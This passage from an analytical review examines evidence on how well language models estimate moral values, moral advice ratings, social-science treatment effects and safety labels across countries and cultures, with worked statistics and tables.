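A larger study, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026), found a clearer pattern. The researchers had models estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a moral questionnaire. The questionnaire uses a five-point scale and covers six values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The human answers came from 90,802 people, and the researchers weighted them to match each country's population by age and sex. Dolan (2026) describes the study in detail in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*.

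The models tended to overestimate overall moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and to underestimate it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Among individual values, they tended to overestimate care and authority in Western countries, and to underestimate equality and purity in most countries, especially less Western ones.

To measure the total error for a country, the researchers squared the errors on the six values, added them and took the square root. For example, estimates that were half a point too low on every value would produce a total error of √(6 × 0.25), or 1.22. This measure doesn't distinguish between estimates that are too high and ones that are too low. The total errors were largest in the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language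 Models* (2026) describes a map from the paper that shows GPT-4o was more accurate about overall moral concern in Western countries.

Language didn't explain the result, because the models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations when prompted in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. For this test, the researchers used translated questions to survey another 4,666 people in nine countries where English isn't the main language, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models also underestimated non-Western populations' moral values on a second questionnaire, Morality-as-Cooperation, which treats morality as a set of ways to cooperate, such as helping family and returning favors. Its human data covered 63 countries and 29 languages.

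Zewail and colleagues compare the pattern to human stereotyping, in which people see their own group as more virtuous than others. A simpler explanation is that a model could make much the same errors by giving one estimate for everyone. Suppose people's answers average 3.2 in Western countries and 4.0 elsewhere, and the model estimates 3.5 for both. Its estimate would be 0.3 points too high for the West and 0.5 points too low for the rest. The model would favor the West only in that its estimate is somewhat closer to the Western average. This would be the same flattening that Eriksson and colleagues found for everyday norms.

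Differences in how people use rating scales could also contribute. In some countries, people more readily choose the top of a scale or agree with a statement regardless of what it says. A model might accurately describe what Nigerians value and still mispredict how emphatically they answer surveys. The second questionnaire doesn't rule this out, because it also uses ratings. But a general habit of giving high ratings should raise the ratings of all values by similar amounts, so it can't easily explain why models overestimate some values and underestimate others in the same country.

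The models in this study are now old. The main results come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the study also tested Google's Gemini Pro and Meta's Llama models. Newer models might do better on moral values, but the models released in early 2026 still understated national differences in manners. The people surveyed answered online, so they may not represent the general population, as with the mostly student samples for everyday norms. The models' errors about the general population could therefore be larger than the study measured.

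Models are sometimes closer to Persian speakers than to English speakers. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* had people answer moral dilemmas in Persian or English. In one dilemma, they rated how moral it would be to hand an employee over to smugglers to save the other employees, on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings averaged about 2.8 in Persian and 3.9 in English. ChatGPT gave the act a 2 and Claude Sonnet gave it a 3, so both were closer to the Persian speakers. Both groups rated doing nothing at about 2.1, but Claude gave it a 4, so English-speaking raters alone would have revealed that error.

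### Americans as judges of moral advice

In grading tests, people have often preferred a model's moral writing to a human's. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had 286 American adults compare ten pairs of short passages, each pair with one passage by an undergraduate and one by GPT-4. The passages explained why an act, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. The researchers chose the best human passages from those of 68 students but used GPT-4's first answer each time.

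The raters didn't know that a computer had written any of the passages, and only seven guessed it. For each pair, they chose the better passage on ten qualities or stated no preference. They judged GPT-4's passages more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous, and agreed with those passages more. They saw no clear difference in compassion.

The paper reports a large effect, r = −0.64, where the minus sign means a preference for GPT-4. The researchers calculated r by dividing a test statistic by the square root of the number of raters, so it mostly shows how consistently people leaned toward GPT-4, rather than how far. It isn't a correlation between ratings. The median overall score was −1.4, on a scale from −10 (always preferred GPT-4) to 10 (always preferred the student). For comparison, a person who chose GPT-4 for five pairs and the student for three, with no preference on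 the other two, would score −2, a stronger preference than the median.

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) used a tougher comparison than undergraduates. They compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who writes *The Ethicist*, an advice column in *The New York Times*. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. The raters found GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. In another study in the paper, people slightly preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary Americans.

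### How much of the grade is style

People may have rewarded the models' writing style as well as their advice. In Aharoni and colleagues' test, GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' averaged 324, even though the researchers had told the model to keep its answers short. After the researchers told raters that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80% of them identified it more than half the time. About 70% said that word choice set the passages apart, and the same share mentioned length. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, argues that style accounts for the high ratings.

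*A moral Turing test* (2026) examined which features of a text influence readers. The researchers collected moral judgments and justifications from people and from versions of GPT-3.5, then asked other people to guess the source and say whether they agreed. They linked these responses to features such as cues of formal reasoning and cost-benefit language. Both are partly style and partly substance, since weighing costs and benefits is also a way of thinking about a moral problem.

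Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tried to hold style constant by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example. They then had it advise on 20 dilemmas from his column that appeared after the model's release, so it couldn't have read his answers. The raters in their first study were online participants, business students and a small panel of academics and clergy.

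With the styles matched, GPT-4 and Appiah did about equally well. When people rated one piece of advice at a time for usefulness, the ratings differed by only 0.11 points on a seven-point scale, which could have been chance. When they saw both pieces and had to choose, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. In a second study with new participants, the figure was 53.7%.

This suggests that style explains part of GPT-4o's earlier advantage over Appiah, but the comparison is loose because the model, dilemmas and questions also differed. GPT-4 may also have been more or less persuasive than Appiah, even when given an example of his writing. Terwiesch told Scientific American that it is hard to separate the appeal of a model's moral advice from its delivery, because a persuasive writer can convince readers that the advice is good.

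Matching the style doesn't remove shared assumptions, either. In the robbery example, GPT-4 wrote that the gunman had violated the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". This appeal to individual rights may have impressed American readers because they would make the point the same way. Readers who think of wrongs mainly as failures of duty to family or community might find the same passage less wise, even if they condemned the robbery just as strongly.

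### Would raters elsewhere agree?

No published study appears to have used raters from another country to repeat either Aharoni and colleagues' test or the comparison of GPT-4o with Appiah. The closest is Meincke and colleagues' panel of 18 experts, which included academics from European as well as American universities. The panel chose GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time, but it was too small to show a reliable preference, let alone a difference between countries.

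Researchers have studied trust in artificial moral advisors in 12 countries, but people's willingness to rely on a machine for moral guidance is different from how they rate a particular piece of advice without knowing its source. Meincke and colleagues found a wide gap between these measures. Before people had read any advice, they preferred an AI advisor to a human expert for only 27.4% of the dilemmas. Other participants, who read both pieces of advice without knowing the sources, chose the AI's 53.7% of the time. The question also changed from whose advice people would want to which advice was more useful, so the gap doesn't measure distrust alone. Still, people in a country could have little trust in AI advisors and rate their advice highly, or the reverse.

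Some of the scenarios in Aharoni and colleagues' study would make it informative to repeat abroad. Half the scenarios break a social convention without directly harming anyone, and Americans preferred GPT-4's passages less strongly on these than on the moral ones. In one of these, someone eats with their fingers in a restaurant. People normally eat this way in much of India or Ethiopia, so a rater there might wonder why either passage discusses whether it is acceptable.

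## Predicting the results of social science experiments

People also use language models to predict what would change someone's answer. For example, a health department might want to know whether a text message will persuade more people to get vaccinated. To test this with real people, researchers randomly assign some participants to receive the message and others to a control group. The treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' average responses.

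### Why two good averages can give a bad difference

Suppose support for a carbon tax, on a scale from 0 to 100, averages 60 in the control group and 63 among people who read an argument for the tax. The treatment effect is 3 points. A model that predicts 62 for the control group and 61 for the readers is off by only 2 points for each group, but it predicts an effect of −1, so it gets the direction wrong. A model that predicts 75 and 78 is off by 15 points for each group but gets the effect exactly right.

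The error in a predicted effect is the error for the treated group minus the error for the control group, so any error the groups share cancels out. Errors they don't share can easily be as large as the effect, because effects tend to be small. A 2-point error is small relative to an average of 60, but it is two-thirds of an effect of 3.

Shared assumptions therefore cause different problems here. If a model's American assumptions lead it to overestimate support for the tax equally in both groups, the error cancels out when the groups are compared. But mistaken assumptions about what persuades people can distort the predicted difference between the groups. For instance, a model might expect an appeal to personal freedom to work in Japan because it has read about such appeals working in the United States.

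### Seventy experiments on Americans

The best-known test is *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, which Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments that had measured 469 effects in nationally representative samples totaling 119,330 Americans. They gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, descriptions of hypothetical Americans along with the experimental messages and survey questions, and asked it how those people would respond. Its predicted effect was the difference between its simulated responses in two conditions.

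The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalyzed the data that Ashokkumar and colleagues released and report a correlation of .81 across the 156 comparisons for which the original researchers had stated hypotheses. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, had reported a correlation of .85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects.

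GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people who tried to predict the same results. Pooled forecasts are a tougher comparison than the individuals in the everyday norms test. According to a commentary by Steve Bickley, of the economics school at Queensland University of Technology, combining the model's and the people's forecasts gave more accurate predictions than either alone, which suggests that the two drew on somewhat different information.

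Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested predictions of 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many interventions at once. The correlations were lower, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

An earlier test on a single large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions gave a similar result. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, found that GPT-4's forecasts correlated .89 with the measured effects, compared with .87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts. The forecasts of GPT-3.5, the model whose moral ratings had correlated .95 with Americans', correlated only .07. This is only one model on one experiment, but it suggests that a model can match people's average answers very well and still predict poorly what changes them.

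### The right order but the wrong size

GPT-4 was much better at ranking the effects than at estimating their size. Its predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Predicting exactly double the true effect is no more accurate than predicting no effect. If a message raises support by 2 points, forecasts of 4 and 0 are both off by 2.

Shao and colleagues found that GPT-4's raw predictions reduced the average squared error by only 10% compared with always predicting zero. When they shrank the predictions for each study by a factor estimated from the other studies, the reduction was 66%, about what one would expect from a correlation of .81 (.81² = .66). Estimating that factor requires results from human experiments, and the ones in this archive were all American, so these data don't show whether the same factor would suit predictions about Indonesians.

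Small real effects also make it easy for a prediction to look accurate. Shao and colleagues counted how often they could establish, after allowing for sampling error, that a prediction was within 0.20 standard deviations of the human effect. GPT-4 passed this test on 58 of the 156 comparisons, and a constant prediction of zero passed on 72. Zero also passed on 42 of GPT-4's 58, so those provide no evidence that the model responded to the treatment. GPT-4 passed where zero failed on the other 16, which is evidence that it did respond, because a simulation that ignored the treatment but was as noisy as GPT-4 would be expected to do this only about 1.6 times.

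So GPT-4 learned something real about what influences Americans. But the 58 successes would be misleading on their own, as would the high within-society correlations for everyday norms.

Newer models can also underestimate effects. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate participants in a US experiment whose message said that 79% of Americans think people in the country should try to fight global warming. The message shifted human participants' beliefs about climate norms by 0.351 standard deviations, but simulated participants' beliefs by only 0.065. It hardly changed either group's intentions, so the model's prediction for intentions agreed with the human result. Two smaller models, Qwen and Gemma, predicted slightly negative effects on intentions, and their predictions also counted as agreeing.

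### Memory or shared assumptions

A model could also predict an experiment's result because the published paper was in its training data. This concern is separate from shared assumptions, since a model can repeat a memorized result without any assumptions about people. Sharing Americans' assumptions, unlike memorization, could let a model predict the result of an American experiment that nobody has run yet.

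Some of the 70 studies had been neither published nor posted online by the time GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't have read about them. If memory explained most of GPT-4's success, it should have been less accurate on these studies. Ashokkumar and colleagues report that the correlations remained high for them. In the working paper, Hewitt and colleagues reported a correlation of .90 for unpublished studies, slightly above the .85 for all the studies.

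Evidence from more recent models is stronger. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had models without web search read the plans that economists register before running a study and forecast results that came out only after the models' training data ended. For GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, 862 questions from 21 papers released since May met this condition. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Its average squared error was 47% lower than that of always predicting zero and 39% lower than that of predicting the average effect in the other papers.

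Vivalt also prompted the models to flag any result they recalled. They flagged none from the papers in the sample, but some from papers that Vivalt had excluded because their findings were already public. A few results may still have leaked into the training data, but Vivalt reports that the overall error comes mainly from a few badly forecast papers, so removing a paper whose results had leaked wouldn't change the total much.

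Overestimation had also mostly disappeared. The slope of the line relating GPT-6 Astra's forecasts to the reported effects was 0.86, where 1 would mean the forecasts were the right size on average. It isn't clear whether better models caused this improvement, because the methods also differed. Vivalt asked for the effect directly, whereas Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 imagine individual participants and calculated the effect from their answers.

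A model can recognize an experiment without remembering its numbers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognized the climate-norm experiment in all 20 attempts but never reproduced the 79% figure on which the experiment's message was based.

Memory is therefore a poor explanation of these results, at least for the newer studies. Shared assumptions could still explain the results for the 70 experiments, because every participant was American. Even an unpublished experiment on Americans tests the model on a culture it shares.

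Comparing groups of Americans helps a little. Bickley reports that GPT-4 did broadly well across demographic groups, though some differences in accuracy favored white and Republican samples. The advantage for Republicans is surprising if accuracy comes from a model's resemblance to the group, since the models Santurkar and colleagues tested gave answers least like those of older people and frequent churchgoers, who lean Republican. But white and Black Americans, or Republicans and Democrats, still share far more culture than Americans and Nigerians do.

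There is some evidence from outside the West, but here too the model's training data may have included the results. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a project in which GPT-4 chose the likely outcome of 319 published field experiments, which test interventions in everyday settings instead of surveys. It was right about 78% of the time, but did worse on studies in non-Western contexts. GPT-4 may have learned less about how people there respond, or its training data may have included less about the results of those studies, if writers discuss experiments from Kenya less often than ones from Chicago.

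### Eleven climate interventions in 62 countries

A better test would give people in many countries the same intervention and have models predict the result in each. Li and Ji (2026) did this in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, using data from a climate experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. The original researchers had randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of 11 interventions. One intervention told participants that 99% of climate scientists agree that climate change is happening and that human activity is the main cause. Another asked them to write a letter from their future self.

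The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, for which participants could work on an online task to have up to eight trees planted. Li and Ji converted all three measures to a scale from 0 to 100.

Li and Ji then simulated every participant with three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). Each prompt described a real participant's age, gender, country, education, household appliances, political views and beliefs about the scientific consensus. It also included the text of any intervention that person had received. For comparison, they used two simple regressions to predict the same answers from the same characteristics.

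The models predicted individual answers nearly as well as the regressions did, with average errors of 24.3 to 26.1 points compared with 23.0 and 23.7. Their errors on treatment effects were 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the regressions' 4.3 to 4.4. The table compares the models' errors with those of the ordinary linear regression for each outcome.

| Average error, in points | Regression | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Claude 3 Haiku |
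|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual answers: belief | 15.3 | 16.0 | 16.2 | 18.0 |
| Individual answers: policy support | 13.9 | 16.1 | 15.2 | 17.2 |
| Individual answers: tree planting | 39.7 | 40.7 | 42.1 | 43.2 |
| Effects: belief | 3.0 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| Effects: policy support | 2.9 | 5.9 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Effects: tree planting | 7.2 | 14.5 | 16.4 | 8.4 |

The regressions had an advantage in this comparison. Li and Ji fitted a separate regression to the human answers in each group, so the regressions in effect already included information about how people responded to each intervention, while the language models were given only the text. The regressions show how much accuracy was possible with these data, but it would be unfair to conclude from them that a simple formula captures human behavior better than a language model does.

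Much of the regressions' remaining error is probably due to chance in the human results. Splitting 59,508 people among 62 countries and 12 groups leaves about 80 in each group. The regression's average error on individual beliefs, 15.3 points, implies a standard deviation of about 19 points (15.3 × √(π ÷ 2)) if the errors are normally distributed. The difference between two groups of 80 then has a standard error of about 3 points (19 × √(2 ÷ 80)), so even a perfect prediction of each country's true effect would miss the measured effect by about 2.4 points on average, compared with 3.0 for the regression. The models' errors on belief, between 6.5 and 12.5 points, are much too large for sampling error to explain.

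### Why realistic individuals don't guarantee correct effects

Because of the same scatter, a model can be good at predicting individual answers and bad at predicting effects. People with similar profiles hold very different views, so predictions of individual answers will have large errors. Suppose a model's estimates are right on average for the control group but 5 points too high for everyone who received an intervention. With a scatter of 19 points, its average error on the treated individuals rises only from about 15.2 to 15.7 points, while its error on the effect is the full 5 points.

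A researcher who picks a prompt by checking individual answers can therefore pick the wrong one. Li and Ji simulated this by choosing prompts using the control group alone, which isn't enough to calculate an effect. The prompt with the lowest individual error gave the model the actual answers of six similar people from the same country and group. When they used it on the whole experiment, the predicted effects became less accurate in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. For tree planting, Gemini's error on effects grew from 16.4 to 36.7 points and Claude's from 8.4 to 44.2.

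Another prompt had the model work out the person's values and sense of environmental duty before answering. Its results on individual answers were mixed, but it improved predictions of the effects in 8 of the 9 combinations and reduced the overall error on effects to between 5.4 and 5.8 points.

The countries with the most realistic answers weren't reliably the ones with the most accurate effects. The rank correlation between individual errors and errors on effects was .10, with a confidence interval from .01 to .19. For GPT-4o-mini, only Chile, China and Portugal were among both the ten countries with the lowest individual errors and the ten with the lowest errors on effects. Two random lists of ten from the 62 countries would share 1.6 on average.

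Sampling noise probably makes the .10 too low, as it did with the cross-cultural correlations for everyday norms. But it can't explain the results for the prompts, because the models predicted the same human results each time.

### Attitudes and tree planting

Tree planting produced the largest errors overall, and the models appear to have predicted it partly from attitudes. GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants acted on their belief in climate change more consistently than real people did. Among the real participants, this belief correlated only .11 with tree planting. Among the simulated ones, the correlation was .39 when the prompt gave only a profile, .49 when it added other people's answers, and .75 when it asked the model to consider values first.

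Li and Ji rewrote three of the interventions to check what the model was responding to. In one rewrite, the message about scientific consensus attributed climate change to natural cycles instead of human activity. GPT-4o-mini had overestimated how much the original message would increase belief in climate change, and reversing the message reduced that overestimate by 4.5 points, as one would expect if the model's estimates depended on the argument. Its estimates for tree planting did not shift in a consistent direction when the messages changed.

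Telling the model that behavior usually changes less than attitudes do didn't solve the problem. It reduced the error on tree planting by about 2 points for the consensus message but increased it by about 8 points for the letter from the future self, where the model had already underestimated the effect.

Li and Ji conclude that the exaggerated link between attitudes and behavior explains only part of the error. Their results suggest that this part may be small, because the prompt about values produced by far the most exaggerated link yet also the lowest overall error on effects.

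A human grader and a model could easily share the assumption that people act on their convictions. A panel asked whether the simulated participants seemed realistic might well have approved of a committed environmentalist who planted all eight trees. Counting the trees that real people had planted avoids this problem, because the count doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what is plausible.

### Two more climate experiments

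Li and Ji repeated parts of the analysis on two other experiments. One, with 5,948 participants in 12 countries, tested six ways of protecting people against climate disinformation. The other, with 14,837 participants in 27 countries, tested two messages about the scientific consensus.

In the 62-country experiment, the models nearly matched the regressions on individual answers but had twice the regressions' error on effects. This contrast didn't reappear in the 12-country experiment, where the models did worse than the regressions on both, or in the 27-country experiment, where they did about as well on both. Li and Ji therefore don't have a general rule about how large the gap is.

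The results for the prompts held up better. The table gives the average errors in points.

| Experiment | What the prompt added to the profile | Individual answers | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 countries | Nothing | 28.1 | 26.5 |
| 12 countries | Similar people's answers | 21.1 | 19.3 |
| 12 countries | Reasoning about values | 29.7 | 4.3 |
| 27 countries | Nothing | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| 27 countries | Similar people's answers | 10.7 | 3.2 |
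| 27 countries | Reasoning about values | 11.5 | 2.9 |

In both experiments, the prompt that was worst at predicting individual answers was best at predicting treatment effects. The difference is tiny in the 27-country experiment and very large in the 12-country one. One possible reason is that reasoning about values makes each simulated person's answers depend more on their profile. People in the treated and control groups have similar profiles, so the message would matter less and the predicted effects would shrink. If the real effects are small, shrinking the predictions would be enough to make them more accurate, just as always predicting zero did well in the American archive. If this guess is right, the prompt made the predictions more accurate without improving the model's understanding of what persuades people.

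All three experiments were about climate change, where belief is already high in many places, which may limit the effect of messages. The models were also lightweight and much less capable than those available in late 2026. Vivalt's results make it likely that a current model would predict effects with smaller errors. They don't show whether it would predict differences between countries, because the overall error figures pool all the papers. A stronger model also wouldn't remove the statistical reason why individual answers are a poor check on effects.

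### Do the errors follow wealth or politics?

Li and Ji found that all three models were slightly less accurate on individual answers in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, than in other countries. The differences were 0.4 to 1.2 points, and none was clearly significant. A simple Western bias would produce the opposite pattern, with the smallest errors in Western or rich societies. But the result doesn't show that the models represent poorer countries better, because individual errors also depend on how much people within a country disagree.

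The results for effects were more mixed. Claude's errors were 2.3 points smaller in OECD countries, a clear difference, and they were also smaller where more people use the internet or speak English well. GPT-4o-mini's errors were 1.3 points smaller in OECD countries, which could be chance, and Gemini's were practically the same in OECD and other countries. Some models may have a home advantage, as seemed to be the case for moral values. These three didn't show one consistently, perhaps because experimental effects often differ little between countries, as in Many Labs 2.

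The models' accuracy varied more consistently with a person's politics than with their country's wealth. All three models predicted individual answers better for people on the left than for people on the right, by 1.7 to 5.3 points. Their errors in predicting effects were also smaller for people on the left, by 1.2 points for Gemini, 1.9 for GPT-4o-mini and 9.4 for Claude, though only Claude's difference was clearly significant. The models may share more assumptions about climate with left-leaning people, or those people may be easier to predict because many already answer near the top of the scale. In the American experiments, which covered many topics, GPT-4 had been somewhat more accurate for Republicans.

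## Safety labels from raters in different countries

In the climate experiments, researchers could check a model's predictions against the number of trees people had planted. There is no such measure of how hateful a joke is or how harmful a chatbot's reply is, so developers ask people to label examples and treat the labels as the right answers.

### How a label becomes the right answer

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use these labels. They train chatbots on people's preferences, and they train safety classifiers such as Llama Guard, which detect harmful text, on examples that people have marked safe or unsafe. They also test finished models on benchmarks whose answer keys come from human ratings. When raters disagree, developers usually average the ratings or take a majority vote.

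A narrow rater pool can make a classifier look more accurate than it is. If Americans label both the training and test examples, a high score doesn't measure how often raters in other countries would disagree with the classifier.

### Datasets with more varied raters

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports safety ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. 173 people in the United States and India rated 990 conversations, and another 123 Americans rated 350. The majority of raters disagreed with an in-house safety expert on 34% of the 350, usually because the expert called a conversation unsafe and the majority didn't.

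Some of the conversations are undramatic. *SimBench* (2025) reproduces one in which a person says they are fine and the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. Raters had to decide whether this was unsafe for any reason.

In *D3CODE* (2024), Davani, Díaz and colleagues had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate how offensive 4,554 English-language social media comments were. Raters from different regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned groups defined by religion, gender or sexual orientation.

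CREHate is a dataset of 1,580 posts that 1,061 people in Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labeled as hate speech or not. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) found that the majority label was the same in all five countries for only 56.2% of the posts.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries rated replies from 21 models in 8,011 conversations. The paper reports that most participants wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers but disagreed about whether a model should reflect their values. The sample still skews white, Western and educated.

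*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 AI-generated images with their prompts, each rated by many people of varied age, gender and ethnicity. A companion study, *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), found that its 637 raters consistently thought the images would be more harmful to other people than to themselves.

### One post in five countries

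One of the Australian posts in CREHate mentions "special treatment" and uses a slur for Aboriginal Australians. Five people in each country labeled it. Most called it hate speech in Australia, the United Kingdom and South Africa, but not in the United States or Singapore.

A classifier trained on the American label would label the post harmless, and American raters would mark that as correct. The Americans may have rated the post differently from the Australians because they didn't know the word, rather than because they held different values.

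With only five raters per country, though, countries can end up with different labels by chance. Suppose 60% of people in both Australia and the United States would call a post hateful. A majority of five raters would call it hateful 68% of the time, so the two countries' labels would differ 43% of the time (2 × 0.68 × 0.32).

To test how much of the disagreement between countries was due to chance, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups of five from the 25 people who had labeled each post, regardless of country. Over 100,000 repetitions, the random groups agreed more than pairs of countries did on average, by 2.58 standard deviations, so chance doesn't explain all the disagreement. But even the closest pair, Australia and the United Kingdom, disagreed on 16% of posts, compared with 26% for Singapore and South Africa, the pair that disagreed most. Much of this disagreement would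 probably appear between any two panels of this size.

The researchers also recruited raters through different companies: Prolific in Australia, the United Kingdom and South Africa, Amazon's Mechanical Turk in the United States, and Tictag in Singapore. Singapore's labels tended to differ most from the others, and some of that difference could come from the kind of people who work for Tictag.

The language models tested tended to match safety labels from Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States better than those from Singapore and South Africa. Shared assumptions between the models and raters in the first three countries could explain this. But raters in those three countries also agree more with one another, so a model that always gave the most common label across all five countries would probably show the same pattern.

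### Separating culture from age, gender and ethnicity

Raters in two countries can differ in traits such as age and gender as well as in culture. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) tried to separate these influences using existing datasets.

A search for safety datasets that recorded both raters' demographics and some geographic information, such as country of birth, found only eight among 1,062 candidate records. The share of safety datasets that record geography could still be above 1%, because the search terms would also have matched papers without any ratings. Even so, researchers have very little data for comparing safety labels across countries. None of the eight datasets had balanced its raters by both culture and demographics.

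Saakyan and colleagues assigned raters to cultural zones, such as Protestant Europe or Latin America, using a map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. The map places countries by how their residents answered the World Values Survey, and its zones also reflect history and religion. The Latin America zone, for instance, includes the Philippines.

They then fitted a multilevel model, a regression that separates differences between groups from differences between individual raters and items. For rater i and item j, it can be written as:

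ratingᵢⱼ = β₀ + zoneᵢ + ethnicityᵢ + ageᵢ + genderᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here β₀ is a baseline rating, and the next four terms adjust it for everyone in a group. The term uᵢ is how much stricter or more lenient one rater is than others in the same groups, vⱼ is how harmful people in general find the item, and εᵢⱼ is whatever remains. For yes-or-no labels, the same sum predicts the logarithm of the odds of an "unsafe" label.

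In PRISM, where ratings run to 100, raters born in the Latin America zone rated replies 4.7 points more harmful than raters of the same ethnicity, age and gender born in English-speaking countries. The variance of uᵢ was 134, so two random people from the same groups typically differed by about 13 points. Some of that difference comes from the conversations they chose, since each participant rated their own.

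Saakyan and colleagues tested whether culture matters by fitting the model with and without the cultural zones and checking whether the zones improved the fit by more than chance would. The table shows the percentage by which each set of information reduced the variance between raters. "n.s." means the improvement in fit wasn't statistically significant.

| Dataset | Demographics alone | Zone alone | Zone added to demographics |
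|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 8.9 | 2.6 | −0.3 (n.s.) |
| CulturalFrames | 4.4 (n.s.) | 18.4 | 18.5 |
| PRISM | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| DICES (990 conversations) | 7.4 | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| NLPositionality | 10.5 (n.s.) | 1.7 (n.s.) | 2.1 (n.s.) |
| D3CODE | 0.8 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| CREHate | 5.6 | 0.4 (n.s.) | 1.1 |
| Severity | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

Cultural zone improved the fit in six of the eight datasets when used alone, and in a different six when added to demographics. The evidence that culture matters is fairly consistent, but the effect is small. Zones reduced the variance between raters by an average of 5.1% alone and 4.6% when added to demographics.

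CulturalFrames raises those averages considerably. Without it, the 4.6% falls to 2.7%. In that dataset, people from each culture rated a separate set of AI-generated images for stereotypes, so the difference between zones could come from the images as much as from the raters.

However, the model can miss some cultural differences because it gives each zone a single adjustment for all items. If raters in one zone are stricter about blasphemy and more lenient about insults to foreigners, the two differences can cancel out. The zone would then seem to have no effect, even though its raters disagreed with others on many items.

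### Where the 10% estimate comes from

Saakyan and colleagues therefore also looked for individual items that only one cultural group would call unsafe. They divided countries into four groups using the map's two axes. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. American raters fall in the secular, self-expression group, and Indian raters in the traditional, survival group.

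Suppose k of a group's n raters call an item unsafe. The researchers estimated the probability, H, that more than half of people like these raters would call it unsafe. They first treated every possible share of "unsafe" votes as equally likely, which gives the share a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution after the raters vote. For each group, they then multiplied its H by 1 − H for every other group. They counted the item as culturally sensitive if the result was above 0.5 for exactly one group.

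One commenter in D3CODE calls the Roman Catholic Church disgusting and asks how many more decades it will need to "wise up". All five raters from traditional, self-expression societies found the comment offensive, so H for that group is 1 − 0.5⁶, or 0.984. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expression societies did, so their H is 0.5⁹, or 0.002. For these two groups alone, the score is 0.984 × (1 − 0.002), or 0.98.

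Between 10.9% and 13.9% of items were culturally sensitive in DIVE, DICES, D3CODE and CREHate, compared with 3.0% in a survey about 66 kinds of harmful content. NLPositionality had only nine items that enough raters from different groups had judged, so its share of 11.1% represents one item. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered the average across datasets from 10.5% to 3.4%.

The 10% is a share of all items, not just unsafe ones, and it adds up the items that each group alone would flag. A pool drawn entirely from secular, self-expression societies would miss the items that only the other groups flag, which by the same counts make up 8% to 11% in the four larger datasets.

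The method also sets a low bar for counting content as culturally sensitive. In datasets with rating scales, other than the survey of harmful content, any rating above the lowest counted as unsafe, so a D3CODE comment could qualify if most of a group found it even slightly offensive. Each group needed only three raters. If opinion on a comment were evenly divided everywhere and three people from each of two groups rated it, chance alone would make it look culturally sensitive 22% of the time. Larger groups make such chance results rarer, except where opinion is close to evenly divided.

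Chance can't explain the whole result, though. In DICES, 107 conversations were unsafe only to the Indian raters and 23 only to the Americans. If both groups had the same standards, those numbers should be about equal.

But a general difference in strictness could explain much of the gap. A majority of the Indian raters probably considered 22.5% of the conversations unsafe, compared with 12.8% for the Americans. A model could match many of the extra Indian labels by being more cautious in India, without knowing which topics people there find harmful.

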